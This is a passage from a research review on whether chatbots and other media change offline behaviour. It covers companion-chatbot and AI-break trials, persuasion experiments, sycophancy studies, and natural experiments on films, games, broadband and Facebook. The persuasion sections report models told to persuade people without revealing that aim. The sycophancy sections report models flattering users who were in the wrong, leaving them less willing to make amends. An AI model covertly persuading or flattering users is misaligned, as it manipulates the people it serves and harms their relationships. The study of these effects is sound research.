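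Four weeks of daily conversations with a chatbot produced no discernible benefit to psychosocial health compared with a single conversation. This null result is more informative than the one for Replika because roughly 1,800 people finished the daily version and 1,300 the single conversation, enough to detect a difference of about 0.10 SD. It is evidence against chatbots relieving loneliness and, because the trial should also have detected a harm of that size, against a large average harm from an extra two or three hours of chat. However, both groups could keep using AI outside the trial, and a third of the participants in the daily trial had used it for companionship or emotional support in the past year.

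One of the attachment measures, reliance on the model, comes close to measuring offline behavior. Kirk and colleagues scored it from questions about wanting to discuss problems with the model, acting on its advice and using its information. Reliance was 2.7 points higher with the warm models. It was also 8.6 points higher in emotional conversations than in political ones, and this gap grew to 10 points by the last week. The topic of conversation therefore mattered more than the chatbot's friendliness. However, the score combines wanting to talk to the chatbot with acting on its advice, and only acting on its advice is carry-over into offline behavior.

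### Paying people to stop

Trials that take a product away mostly follow *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues. The researchers paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections and compared them with users who carried on as normal.

Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day, which people spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarized, and their well-being rose by about 0.09 SD. Several weeks after the payments for deactivating ended, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the control group.

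This single experiment detected both effects. Use was lower afterward, which is evidence of persistence, and the hours people spent with friends changed, which is a change in offline behavior. Much of the worry about displacement assumes that the time would otherwise have gone to something better, but some of it went to television.

Zhao and colleagues adapted the design for AI assistants in the summer of 2026. They recruited people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites in Chrome and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, which caught people who switched to ChatGPT on their phones. The researchers relied on participants' own reports for use of other assistants on other devices.

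Among those who finished the trial, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group kept to the break completely. The estimates include people who lapsed, so they probably slightly understate the effect of a complete break.

The fourteen-day group also reported more social support (0.10 SD), in addition to the changes in loneliness (−0.10 SD) and in-person contact (0.18 SD) described earlier. In short daily surveys, they counted more interactions with other people, and the gap between the groups widened as the break went on. Working hours didn't change, so the extra contact did not come at the expense of work. People's emotional state and general well-being did not improve.

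The effect Zhao and colleagues found is small and uncertain. They had recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.30 SD, three times as large. The reported p-value implies a confidence interval of about −0.19 to −0.01 for the loneliness estimate, and only estimates of at least 0.09 in either direction would have been statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05, the trial would usually have found nothing significant, and any significant estimate would have overstated the effect by three-quarters or more.

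Zhao and colleagues' main analysis also differs from the one they registered in advance. They had planned to compare the groups' scores at the end of the break, adjusting for scores at the start. The published analysis uses every survey taken during the break, which reduces noise and makes small effects easier to detect. They disclose the change and report that the registered kind of model, reweighted for dropout, gave estimates similar in size and direction. This supports the estimated size of the effect but does less to rule out chance, since a model that uses fewer surveys will normally have a wider margin of error.

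The researchers also didn't adjust the loneliness p-value for multiple tests, because loneliness was one of two outcomes they had registered as separate predictions. Correcting for just those two would have raised the p-value from 0.028 to 0.056, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Participants' expectations are harder to deal with. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks, and many people believe that less technology means more human contact. Someone who has given up ChatGPT for two weeks, for an $80 bonus, may look harder for signs that it did them good. Zhao and colleagues gave the comparison group a one-day break partly to reduce this effect, but going without ChatGPT for a day isn't much of a sacrifice.

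Participants' expectations probably don't fully explain the results. People who wanted to please the researchers would probably also have said that they felt happier, and the participants didn't say this. However, their later reports of AI use didn't match their ChatGPT records, which suggests that their answers leaned toward what a successful break should look like. All the outcomes about other people also come from the participants' own reports. A count of calls and messages from their phones would have been a useful check.

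In an analysis they label exploratory, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether loneliness fell because people socialized more. People who were socializing more a week into the break were less lonely at the end. The estimated drop in loneliness was 0.025 SD through extra time socializing and, in a separate model, 0.054 SD through more satisfying contact. This analysis has the same weakness as adjusting for chosen use of ChatGPT. The researchers randomized the break, but participants chose how much to socialize, so someone who happened to have a good two weeks would both see more people and feel less lonely.

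In written answers at the end of the trial, 41.5% of the fourteen-day group described better social interactions and 42.3% described little or no change. The average effect of 0.10 SD may therefore combine a noticeable improvement for some people with no change for others.

Studies of social media suggest that a conclusive chatbot trial would have to be large. Allcott and colleagues' experiment on Facebook and Instagram, run before the 2020 election, found that six weeks off Facebook improved users' emotional state by 0.06 SD. A trial that compares two groups at the end needs about 4,400 people in each to detect an effect that small reliably.

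### Giving and taking away

Trials that give people a chatbot measure its early effects on mostly new users, and trials that take one away measure what existing users regain by stopping. Neither effect is quite what people mean when they ask whether chatbots have harmed friendships.

Consider a woman who would see friends four evenings a week if she had never used a companion app. After a year with it she sees them twice a week. When she gives the app up for a fortnight, she sees them two and a half times, because a few of her friends have stopped calling. The app has cost her two evenings a week:

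4 − 2 = (2.5 − 2) + (4 − 2.5)

The first bracket is the half evening that comes back during the break, and the second is the one and a half evenings that don't come back, or haven't yet. A trial that took the app away from people like her would estimate a loss of half an evening, a quarter of the real loss. A trial that gave the app to similar people for three weeks might not detect a loss, because their friends would not have stopped calling yet. Small estimates from both trials can therefore be consistent with either a small effect or a large one that builds up slowly.

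A trial that takes a product away can also get the direction of the effect wrong. If the woman misses her companion and spends the fortnight at home feeling low, she sees friends less during the break than before it. The app would then seem to help her socialize, when the drop came from the distress of quitting. Longer breaks would help because they give people time to get over quitting and friendships time to recover.

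In the ChatGPT trial, loneliness dropped more among people who had had an account for longer. This would be expected if people gradually start turning to assistants at times when they used to turn to each other. But the trial did not randomize when people opened their accounts, so the finding could instead reflect differences between early and later adopters, such as their jobs or how much other company they have.

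The effect on loneliness also outlasted the break, as the habit experiments showed. If displacement depended only on current use, the gap in loneliness should have closed once use recovered. It may have lasted because friendships build over time, so someone who got back in touch with an old colleague during the break might still be having lunch with them afterward. Or the people who had given up AI for longer may have kept believing that the break had done them good.

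The two kinds of trial also attract different people. Trials that give people a chatbot tend to miss those who would seek one out. Trials that take one away recruit users who will stop for a modest payment, so they estimate the effect on people for whom stopping is fairly easy. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for four hours a night may refuse $40 a week to give it up, and so may a programmer who needs an assistant for work.

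The two kinds of trial also provide different evidence about habit. If people keep using a chatbot after a trial that gives them one, some of them took to it, either through habit or by discovering its value. If people use a chatbot less after a trial that takes it away, the break weakened something, which could be a habit or a mistaken belief that they couldn't manage without it. Facebook users cut back for weeks after their break, but there was no detectable drop in ChatGPT users' records. Someone who needs an assistant for work every morning may easily go back to it for reasons unrelated to habit.

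Zhao and colleagues point out that trials of new users will get harder to run as fewer people remain who have never used AI. The remaining non-users may soon be mostly young children and adults who avoid the technology on principle, and trials with either group would show little about how a chatbot changes the life of a typical person who starts using one.

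## Experiments on whether people act on what a chatbot says

If a chatbot's words can change what someone does, one conversation may be enough, so carry-over is fairly easy to test. Researchers randomly assign people to different conversations of similar length and compare what they do afterward. Because the conversations take about the same time, displacement can't explain a difference in behavior, and neither can habit if people talk to the chatbot only once.

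### Signing real petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK:

1. Each participant rated their support for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs on farms.
2. About four in five then chatted with an AI model that had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest chatted with a model about something neutral, such as recycling. The average conversation took seven minutes.
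3. Everyone rated the petition again.
4. The researchers asked whether they wanted to sign. Anyone who said yes could open the petition, type in their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organization behind it, and submit the form. People could give up at any point, and only those who finished counted as having signed.

In the first experiment, the persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points over the neutral one. In the second, which used newer models and instructions aimed at getting people to act, it raised signing by 19.7 points. The two experiments also used partly different petitions, so the newer models may not explain the larger effect.

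Requests for money and effort had less effect. In the first experiment, participants who had the persuasive conversation gave the organization 8 pence more from a bonus worth between 50 pence and £4. They also clicked a button 2.3 more times, out of a possible 100, to raise money for it. The clicking result was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

People signed on a screen, but outside the chatbot, and their names went on a public campaign, so signing counts as carry-over. Hackenburg and colleagues note that they paid people to give a chatbot their attention, which campaigners can't easily do, and that signing a petition takes little effort. Two other limits matter for claims of harm. The models had been instructed to persuade, whereas most worries about companion chatbots concern influence that arises without such instructions. The form also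 appeared minutes after the conversation, so nobody had to remember the chatbot's arguments or find an occasion to act on them.

### Why facts changed opinions but not signatures

Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions. Those measurements would still be a useful guide to behavior if the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by comparing the conditions within each experiment. The first experiment had 15 conditions (five models, each with three kinds of instructions), and the correlation between a condition's effect on support and its effect on signing was 0.05. The second had eight conditions, one for each persuasion strategy, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

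These correlations are weak evidence because they are based on so few conditions. With 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.47 to 0.55. With eight, the interval for a correlation of 0.18 is about −0.60 to 0.79. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so chance could account for much of their ranking, which would push any correlation toward zero.

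The results for factual arguments are more convincing. The researchers compared models told to argue from facts and evidence about the issue with models given other persuasive instructions.

| Instructions to the model | Rise in support, first experiment | Rise in signing, first experiment | Rise in signing, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give facts about the issue | 0.20 SD | 12 points | 16 points |
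| Persuade in other ways | 0.07 SD | 13 points | 20 points |

Facts had about three times the effect on support but no advantage in signing, and in the second experiment they were the least effective of the eight strategies. Conditions in which people said they had learned more also changed opinions more (correlation 0.87 in the first experiment), but reported learning didn't predict signing (−0.15).

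Hackenburg and colleagues explain this with a distinction from research on election campaigns, between changing people's minds and getting people who already agree to act. Suppose Dana rates a petition to protect trees at 2 out of 7 and Eli rates it at 6. Twenty facts about woodland move Dana to 4, which is a large change, but people in the middle of the scale rarely give a campaign their email address. Eli learns little and stays at 6, but he signs because someone finally asked him to. The effect on Dana would appear only in an opinion survey, and the effect on Eli only in a count of signatures.

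The data fit this account. The chatbot affected opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, and affected signing mainly among people who already supported it. One of the more effective strategies was to have people plan when, where and how they would act, a technique psychologists designed to help people follow through on their intentions.

A chatbot could lower a user's opinion of a friend without changing how they treat that friend. It could also prompt a user to make a break with their family that they had long been considering, without changing their opinions. A questionnaire about attitudes would miss the second case, which may be the more dangerous one.

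### Giving away real money

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional fundraisers whose firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. Each of 2,888 people chatted by text with a fundraiser, with Claude, or with a model discussing a neutral subject, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

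The fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the neutral conversation, and Claude by 21.3 pence. The fundraisers may have been at a disadvantage because they had to type their answers and couldn't paste in prepared ones.

Claude had instructions to give facts about what a donation achieves. Such facts give a supporter a new reason to act, while facts about how bad a problem is do not, which could explain the apparent conflict with the petition results. The experiment can't confirm that the facts about donations made the difference, because Claude used only one strategy.

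About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation. In their related experiments on political opinions, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

Fading limits the harm a single conversation can do to someone's general conduct, but it offers less protection when the act is hard to undo. The charity kept the first donation, and a woman who falls out with her sister after following a chatbot's advice may still not be speaking to her long after forgetting the conversation.

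### Following a chatbot's advice

Petitions and donations are also unlike the topics people usually ask chatbots for advice about. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 UK adults. Participants chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about their situation. Most then discussed a problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. One of the nine groups was a control group, which talked to the same model about hobbies or interests instead.

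Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The rate was a little higher when the model had their personal details (77.7%) than when it didn't (73.6%). More than 60% reported following advice even when the stakes were high.

But 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot made suggestions in their conversations about hobbies too, and some people probably tried a board game it recommended. The 16-point difference therefore compares two kinds of advice and isn't the share of people whom the chatbot caused to do something.

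Self-reported compliance has three other weaknesses:

- People may say yes because they think the researchers want to hear it, or because they remember their own behavior generously.
- The question leaves the standard to them. Someone whom the chatbot told to sleep more, and who went to bed early twice in three weeks, could honestly answer either way.
- Someone may have planned the act already. A person who wanted to update their CV before the conversation can truthfully say that they followed the advice to update it.

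The answers indicate that most people don't dismiss a chatbot's advice, and that more of them report acting on advice about a problem than on suggestions about a hobby. The trial could have come closer to measuring an effect on behavior. Everyone picked a topic before the random assignment, so the control group included people who had chosen careers. Asking everyone who chose careers, in both groups, whether they had since applied for a job would have shown whether the advice led to more applications.

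The advice had no lasting benefit for well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice improved more, but so did people who followed suggestions about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues warn that motivated people may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

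Unlike case reports, the trial also has a comparison group, people who chatted about their hobbies. Roughly 6% to 8% of participants in each condition got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety, and the rate was about the same in the comparison group.

The researchers also screened every reply and blocked the few that their software rated harmful, so the trial provides little evidence about what people do with bad advice.

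### Flattery after a quarrel

Flattery is a more likely source of bad advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 AI models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. When the forum had ruled against the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

They then ran three experiments. In two, participants imagined being the person in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Afterward, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing.

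| Experiment | Belief that they were right, after flattery | Willingness to make amends, after flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with friendly or machine-like replies | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with replies labeled as AI or human | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

It made no detectable difference to either rating whether the reply sounded friendly or whether people thought a human had written it.

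The last column measures intentions. "10% lower" means the average rating fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale, not that 10% fewer people apologized. Judging by its confidence interval, that drop is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Conner and Norman's review showed that experiments usually change behavior less than they change intentions, so the effect on actual apologies would probably be smaller. But Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same title that they steered people toward fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing them. A chatbot might have more or less influence over a quarrel that could end a marriage.

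Participants also wrote messages to the other person. They apologized or admitted fault in 75% of cases after a critical reply and 50% after a flattering one. Cheng and colleagues treat this as an exploratory measure of behavior. Writing an apology is closer to apologizing than ticking a box is, but it has few consequences for the writer when nobody will read it.

A bigger problem is that the experiments compared flattery only with criticism. The researchers left out a neutral version because people in their tests often read neutral replies as agreement. In the first experiment, the reported figures imply an average willingness to apologize of about 5.2 out of 7 after criticism and 3.7 after flattery. If people who had read nothing would have scored 4.5, about half of that gap would come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. The experiments therefore can't show how much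 harm flattery does compared with no advice.

A later experiment with 1,099 people, which Ibrahim, Cheng and others added to a longer trial, did include a neutral chatbot. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the flattering version didn't blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and they were no worse at seeing the other side. The experiment measured blame instead of willingness to apologize, so it doesn't contradict the earlier results, but it suggests that criticism produced some of the difference in those results.

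Cheng and colleagues use the word "dependence" in their paper's title, but their evidence for it also comes from ratings. After flattery, people trusted the model more and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. That gives companies a reason to build flattering chatbots, but it isn't evidence that anyone formed a habit.

Warning users about sycophancy doesn't seem to protect them from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a study that recruited 2,800 people and had those who remembered a dispute discuss it with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw the banner and a statement of the harms. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

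### Three weeks of flattery

If flattery makes people less forgiving, repeated conversations might eventually damage their relationships. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran the longer trial, randomly assigning 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where the user's plan was questionable, so uncritical support could do harm.

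People with the flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). They also came closer to preferring the chatbot to friends and family as a source of advice. But they reported spending about as much time with other people (a difference of −0.03 SD, well within chance). Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed people's perceptions but not their behavior.

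The drop in satisfaction was an exploratory result, and the flattered group didn't feel significantly less understood by other people, though one might expect that if their relationships were getting worse. Three weeks may also be too short to see withdrawal, since someone who finds friends a little less rewarding might take months to start turning down invitations. Still, this is one of the few trials that could have detected people withdrawing from friends because of what a companion chatbot says, and the time participants reported spending with others hardly changed.

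*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a shorter trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. It reports that advice from AI can change how willing people say they are to ask other people for advice. Many of the changes appeared with repeated conversations, whether or not the chatbot had any information about the user. But everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so some of those changes might have come from answering the same questions every day.

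### Talking to people who post abuse

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used logs of people's behavior to test whether a chatbot could improve it. With the moderators of seven Reddit communities, they invited users who had recently had an abusive comment removed to talk to a chatbot about how they behaved online. Of the 893 who agreed, none were paid, and some were randomly assigned to a control group that had no conversation.

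In the second round of the experiment, after the researchers had made the chatbot less preachy, 34% of conversations included some self-reflection and 11% included hostility. One user promised to "spread less toxicity online". The researchers then compared each user's comments in the four weeks before and after the removal, and found no significant difference between the groups in how abusive the comments were, whether moderators removed further comments, or how much people posted.

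The trial could easily have missed a small improvement. Each of its two rounds had fewer than 500 people, so at best it could reliably detect changes of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more. In half the conversations, the user sent three messages or fewer. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models. Foote and colleagues add that people with a more abusive history tended to have more hostile conversations, so the users who reflected on their behavior may have had little to improve.

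Even so, what people told the chatbot differed from what they did afterward, so chat logs alone can mislead. Someone who read only the transcripts of this trial would have concluded that it worked. A user who tells a chatbot that he will change, or that he will never speak to his brother again, has expressed an intention, and the log doesn't show whether he acted on it.

### How close each result comes to behavior

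The table places these studies on the scale from attitudes to official records. Comments that moderators removed come closest here to an official record, because moderators remove comments for their own purposes.

| Study | Outcome | Kind of measure | When measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Support for the petition | Attitude | Minutes later | Up 0.15 SD (second experiment) |
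| Ibrahim and colleagues | Satisfaction with social life | Attitude | Over three weeks | Down 0.20 SD |
| Cheng and colleagues | Willingness to make amends | Stated intention | Minutes later | Down 10% to 28% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Following advice | Self-reported action | Two to three weeks later | 75.6%, against 59.5% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Time with other people | Self-reported action | Over three weeks | No detectable change |
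| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Signing | Observed action | Minutes later | Up 12.8 and 19.7 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Share of £1 given | Observed action | Minutes later | Up 21.3 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Share of a new £1 given | Observed action | About 4.5 months later | No detectable change |
| Foote and colleagues | Abusive comments | Observed action | Over four weeks | No detectable change |
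| Foote and colleagues | Having another comment removed | Close to an official record | Over four weeks | No detectable change |

Among the observed actions, chatbots had large effects on those that people could complete within minutes of the conversation, but no detectable effect on what similar people did weeks or months later. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that the delay explains the difference. For instance, the petition and donation experiments asked paid volunteers for one small favor, while the Reddit trial asked unpaid users to give up something that some of them enjoyed.

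None of these experiments observed how people treated their friends or families. The evidence that flattery harms relationships comes from what people said they would do and how satisfied they felt. The one trial in which participants reported on their time with others found no change.

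## Natural experiments on whole populations

Police forces, schools and hospitals already record some of the behavior that trials measure with questionnaires, and their records include people who would never join a study. Researchers can't randomly assign a whole population to a product, but outside events sometimes change how many people use it, such as a film's release, a company's launch in one city before another, or a regulator's objection to a feature. In a natural experiment, researchers treat such an event as if it were random assignment and check the records to see what people did next. This works only if the event happened for reasons unrelated to the behavior in the records.

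### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a companion app becomes available to teenagers in one town in January but not in a similar town nearby. Sports clubs in both towns keep attendance registers, which show how many evenings a month the average teenager attends.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town with the app | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Town without the app | 12 | 11 | −1 |

After the launch, teenagers in the first town attend four evenings fewer than those in the second, but they already attended two fewer before it. Their own attendance fell by three, but it also fell by one in the town without the app, perhaps because of exams. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

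(7 − 10) − (11 − 12) = −2

The average teenager attended an estimated two fewer evenings a month because of the app. This estimate assumes that attendance in the first town would also have fallen by one without the app, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe that town without the app, so researchers check whether attendance in the two towns moved together in earlier years. Even if it did, researchers using this method would wrongly attribute a drop in attendance to the app if the first town's club had lost its coach in February.

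The loss of two evenings is an average over all teenagers, including those who never installed the app. If half of them use it and only users are affected, users lost four evenings on average. The estimate also includes effects that spread between friends. Trials that randomize individuals miss these effects.

### Violent films and assaults

*Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2009) used changes in film audiences as a natural experiment on media and violence. It compared daily film audiences in the United States with assaults recorded by police from 1995 to 2004. A website had rated nearly every film for violence from 0 to 10. *Runaway Bride* counted as nonviolent, *Spider-Man* as mildly violent and *Hannibal* as strongly violent. Because big films draw most of their audience in the first weekends, up to 12 million people saw strongly violent films on some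 weekends and almost nobody did on others.

Dahl and DellaVigna found that violent films were associated with fewer assaults after adjusting for the day of the year, the day of the week and holidays. When they adjusted only for the year, each extra million viewers of strongly violent films was associated with about 3% more assaults. But nonviolent films also appeared to raise crime, which suggested that something else was involved. Studios release their biggest films in summer and around holidays, when people also get into more fights.

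Rain could produce the same result by keeping people off the streets and sending them to the cinema. Dahl and DellaVigna adjusted for the weather and for major television broadcasts. They also predicted each film's daily audience from its audience the following weekend. A film's audience shrinks at a fairly regular rate, so the following weekend's sales indicate its popularity without being affected by this Saturday's rain. The table gives the resulting change in assaults for each extra million viewers.

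| Time of day | Nonviolent films | Mildly violent films | Strongly violent films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon to 6 p.m. | +0.16% | −0.01% | −0.30% |
| 6 p.m. to midnight | −0.63% | −1.09% | −1.30% |
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | −0.60% | −2.05% | −1.92% |

Only the four figures for violent films in the evening and at night are clearly different from zero. In the afternoon, when few people watch violent films, there was no effect.

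The simplest explanation for the evening drop is that people sitting in a cinema can't assault anyone outside it. A million viewers were about 1 in 300 Americans, and a trip to the cinema takes up roughly half the time from six to midnight. If violent people were no more likely than others to go, assaults would fall by about 0.17% (half of 1/300). The drop for strongly violent films was 7.6 times as large, so violent people must have been heavily overrepresented in the audience. Household spending diaries are consistent with this, since single men under 30 were about three times overrepresented at violent films. Selection, usually a nuisance in this research, is part of how the films reduced crime.

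By midnight most of the audience had left, yet assaults fell even more. Dahl and DellaVigna think this is mainly because cinemas rarely serve alcohol. The drop was about 1.5 times as large for assaults involving alcohol or drugs as for other assaults. It was also two to three times as large among offenders aged 21 to 24 as among those aged 17 to 20, who couldn't legally drink. Here displacement reduced harm, because the film replaced a night at a bar.

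### Separating the film from the evening out

Dahl and DellaVigna also estimated the effect of on-screen violence. At night, strongly violent films prevented slightly fewer assaults than mildly violent films did, even though they attracted the most violent people. If content made no difference, a film's effect on crime would depend only on whom it drew away from other activities, and strongly violent films should have prevented the most assaults.

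To estimate how many potential offenders each kind of film attracted, they used the share of a film's online ratings that came from men aged 18 to 29. That share was 46% for nonviolent films and 55% for strongly violent ones. The rise from nonviolent to strongly violent films was 1.72 times the rise from nonviolent to mildly violent ones. If the effect on crime followed the same pattern, the nighttime change for strongly violent films would have been

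−0.60 + 1.72 × (−2.05 + 0.60) ≈ −3.09%

Displacement alone would have reduced assaults by about 3.1%, but they fell by 1.92%. The gap of about 1.2 percentage points is the estimated carry-over, the extra assaults caused by the content.

The carry-over estimate is the weaker of the two. A gap this large would arise by chance about 8 times in 100 if content had no effect, and the calculation assumes that potential offenders choose films much as young men in general do. Dahl and DellaVigna suggest another possible explanation, that a man might see a mildly violent film with his girlfriend and a gory one with his drinking friends.

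The result is consistent with laboratory experiments in which people act more aggressively after violent clips. Those experiments compare a violent clip with a nonviolent one, so they measure only the effect of content. The cinema study compares a violent film with whatever the audience would otherwise have done. A violent film can leave people more aggressive than a comedy would but less aggressive than four hours of drinking would. The viewers also differ, because experimenters decide who sees the violent clip, while cinemagoers choose for themselves. The cinema estimate is the right one for predicting the short-run effect of banning violent films. The laboratory estimate is more useful for a violent trailer shown before a family film, because the audience didn't choose to see the trailer.

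Dahl and DellaVigna estimate that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. Assaults did not rise on the following Monday and Tuesday, or over the next three weeks, so people weren't just postponing their fights. The result doesn't depend on habit, because people at the cinema are off the streets that night whether they go once a year or every week.

The study can't measure the effect of years of watching violence, and its police data leave out the largest American cities. The records also can't show whether the films occupied potential attackers or potential victims. *Advertising, Movies and Crime* challenges the study further by analyzing local markets separately. It found that violent films were associated with more crime in some markets, less in others and no detectable change in the rest. Splitting the data makes each estimate noisier, so some of this variation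 may be due to chance. Some could also be real, because a night out may involve much more drinking in one city than in another.

### Violent games

Games should keep potential offenders busy for much longer than a film does. *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime* (Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward, 2016) compared sales of the 30 bestselling games with American crime records from 2005 to 2011 and found no increase in crime and perhaps a decrease. An earlier version, quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Study Finds Violent Games Reduce Violence* (2013), estimated that a 10% rise in sales of violent games goes with about 0.3% fewer violent crimes. *Understanding the Effects of Violent Video Games on Violent Crime*, a 2011 draft by Engelstätter, Cunningham and Ward, described the same two opposing effects as the film study. The content of violent games raised crime, but time spent playing lowered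 it by more.

These estimates rely on changes in sales over time, so anything else that changed nationally in the same weeks could distort them. Impink, Kielty and colleagues (2020) studied nearly the same years in *Violent Video Games and Crime* and found the opposite. Crime rose by 8% among young people and 2% among adults in the weeks after major releases rated for mature players, but didn't change after the release of games rated suitable for everyone. The increase was absent in counties that ban alcohol sales, which suggests that drinking is part of the explanation. But fewer than 5% of American counties have such a ban, and the main analysis covered only 24 releases.

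Suziedelyte (2021), in *Is it only a game?*, looked more directly at how players spend their time, comparing American boys aged 8 to 18 who happened to be surveyed at different times after the release of popular violent games. Boys played for 15 to 20 minutes more on weekdays after a release and spent less time away from home. They did not report more violence against other people, although in some groups parents reported more destruction of property. The extra playing time appeared four to five months after the release, perhaps because many boys wait for the price to drop. This delay is hard to reconcile with a jump in youth crime within weeks, unless the young people responsible were unusually keen players.

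### Broadband in Norway

Norway had limited funding for broadband access points between 2000 and 2008, so some places got them earlier than others. Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues (2013) used this staggered rollout in *Broadband Internet* and found that greater internet use substantially increased reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes.

Bhuller and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise. Victims may have become more likely to report crimes, offenders may have found it easier to meet victims online, or something people saw online may have made them more likely to offend. They found no sign in data on reporting, police investigations and convictions that reporting explained the rise. They conclude that internet use probably directly affected people's propensity to offend, possibly through pornography. That would be carry-over, but broadband brought dating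 sites, chat rooms and pornography to the same homes at once, so we can't separate their effects by studying the rollout.

*The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder* (Nolte, 2017), a German study, didn't reproduce the finding for rape. It used technical quirks in the broadband network that determined which areas got fast connections, and found no effect on rape and evidence that internet use substituted for child sexual abuse. The two countries' results might differ because their networks reached different people or because the police recorded crimes differently, but either way, one country's estimate is a poor basis for predicting another's.

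### Facebook on campuses and in German towns

Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time, starting with Harvard in 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) compared changes in students' survey answers at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that did not have it yet. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which would move the median student to about the 53rd percentile for poor mental health. The researchers estimated this to be about 22% of the effect of losing a job.

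Selective colleges tended to get Facebook first. Difference-in-differences removes any fixed gap between them and other colleges, but it would fail if mental health at selective colleges was already worsening faster. The study found no such trend before Facebook arrived. It captures effects across a whole campus, including on students who never joined. But it relies on self-reported symptoms, and the Facebook of 2004 had no news feed or phone app.

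*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, 2021) examined attacks on refugees in Germany. It measured anti-refugee sentiment by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany. In weeks with more of these posts, attacks rose more in towns where more people used Facebook than in otherwise similar towns. Local internet and Facebook outages removed this extra rise. In a 2018 article on an early draft, The New York Times wrote that attacks were about 50% more common where Facebook use was one standard deviation above average, and much of the criticism of the study focused on that figure.

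Facebook doesn't publish the number of users in each town, so Müller and Schwarz estimated it partly from activity on Nutella's German Facebook page. Towns with many Nutella fans may differ from other towns in ways that affect how they respond to heated news. The outages are stronger evidence, because a broken cable has little to do with local attitudes toward refugees. Posts on other subjects did not predict attacks, which suggests that the content of the posts affected offline behavior, rather than time spent online. The records don't show whether any attacker had seen the posts.

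### The disputed effect of *13 Reasons Why*

Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenage girl's suicide, worldwide on March 31, 2017. That left no unexposed region for comparison, so researchers used rates from earlier years to estimate how many deaths would have occurred without the series. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues estimated that suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 were 29% higher than expected in April 2017, with 195 additional deaths by the end of the year. A separate team led by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler estimated 94 additional deaths among people aged 10 to 19 in the first three months after the release.

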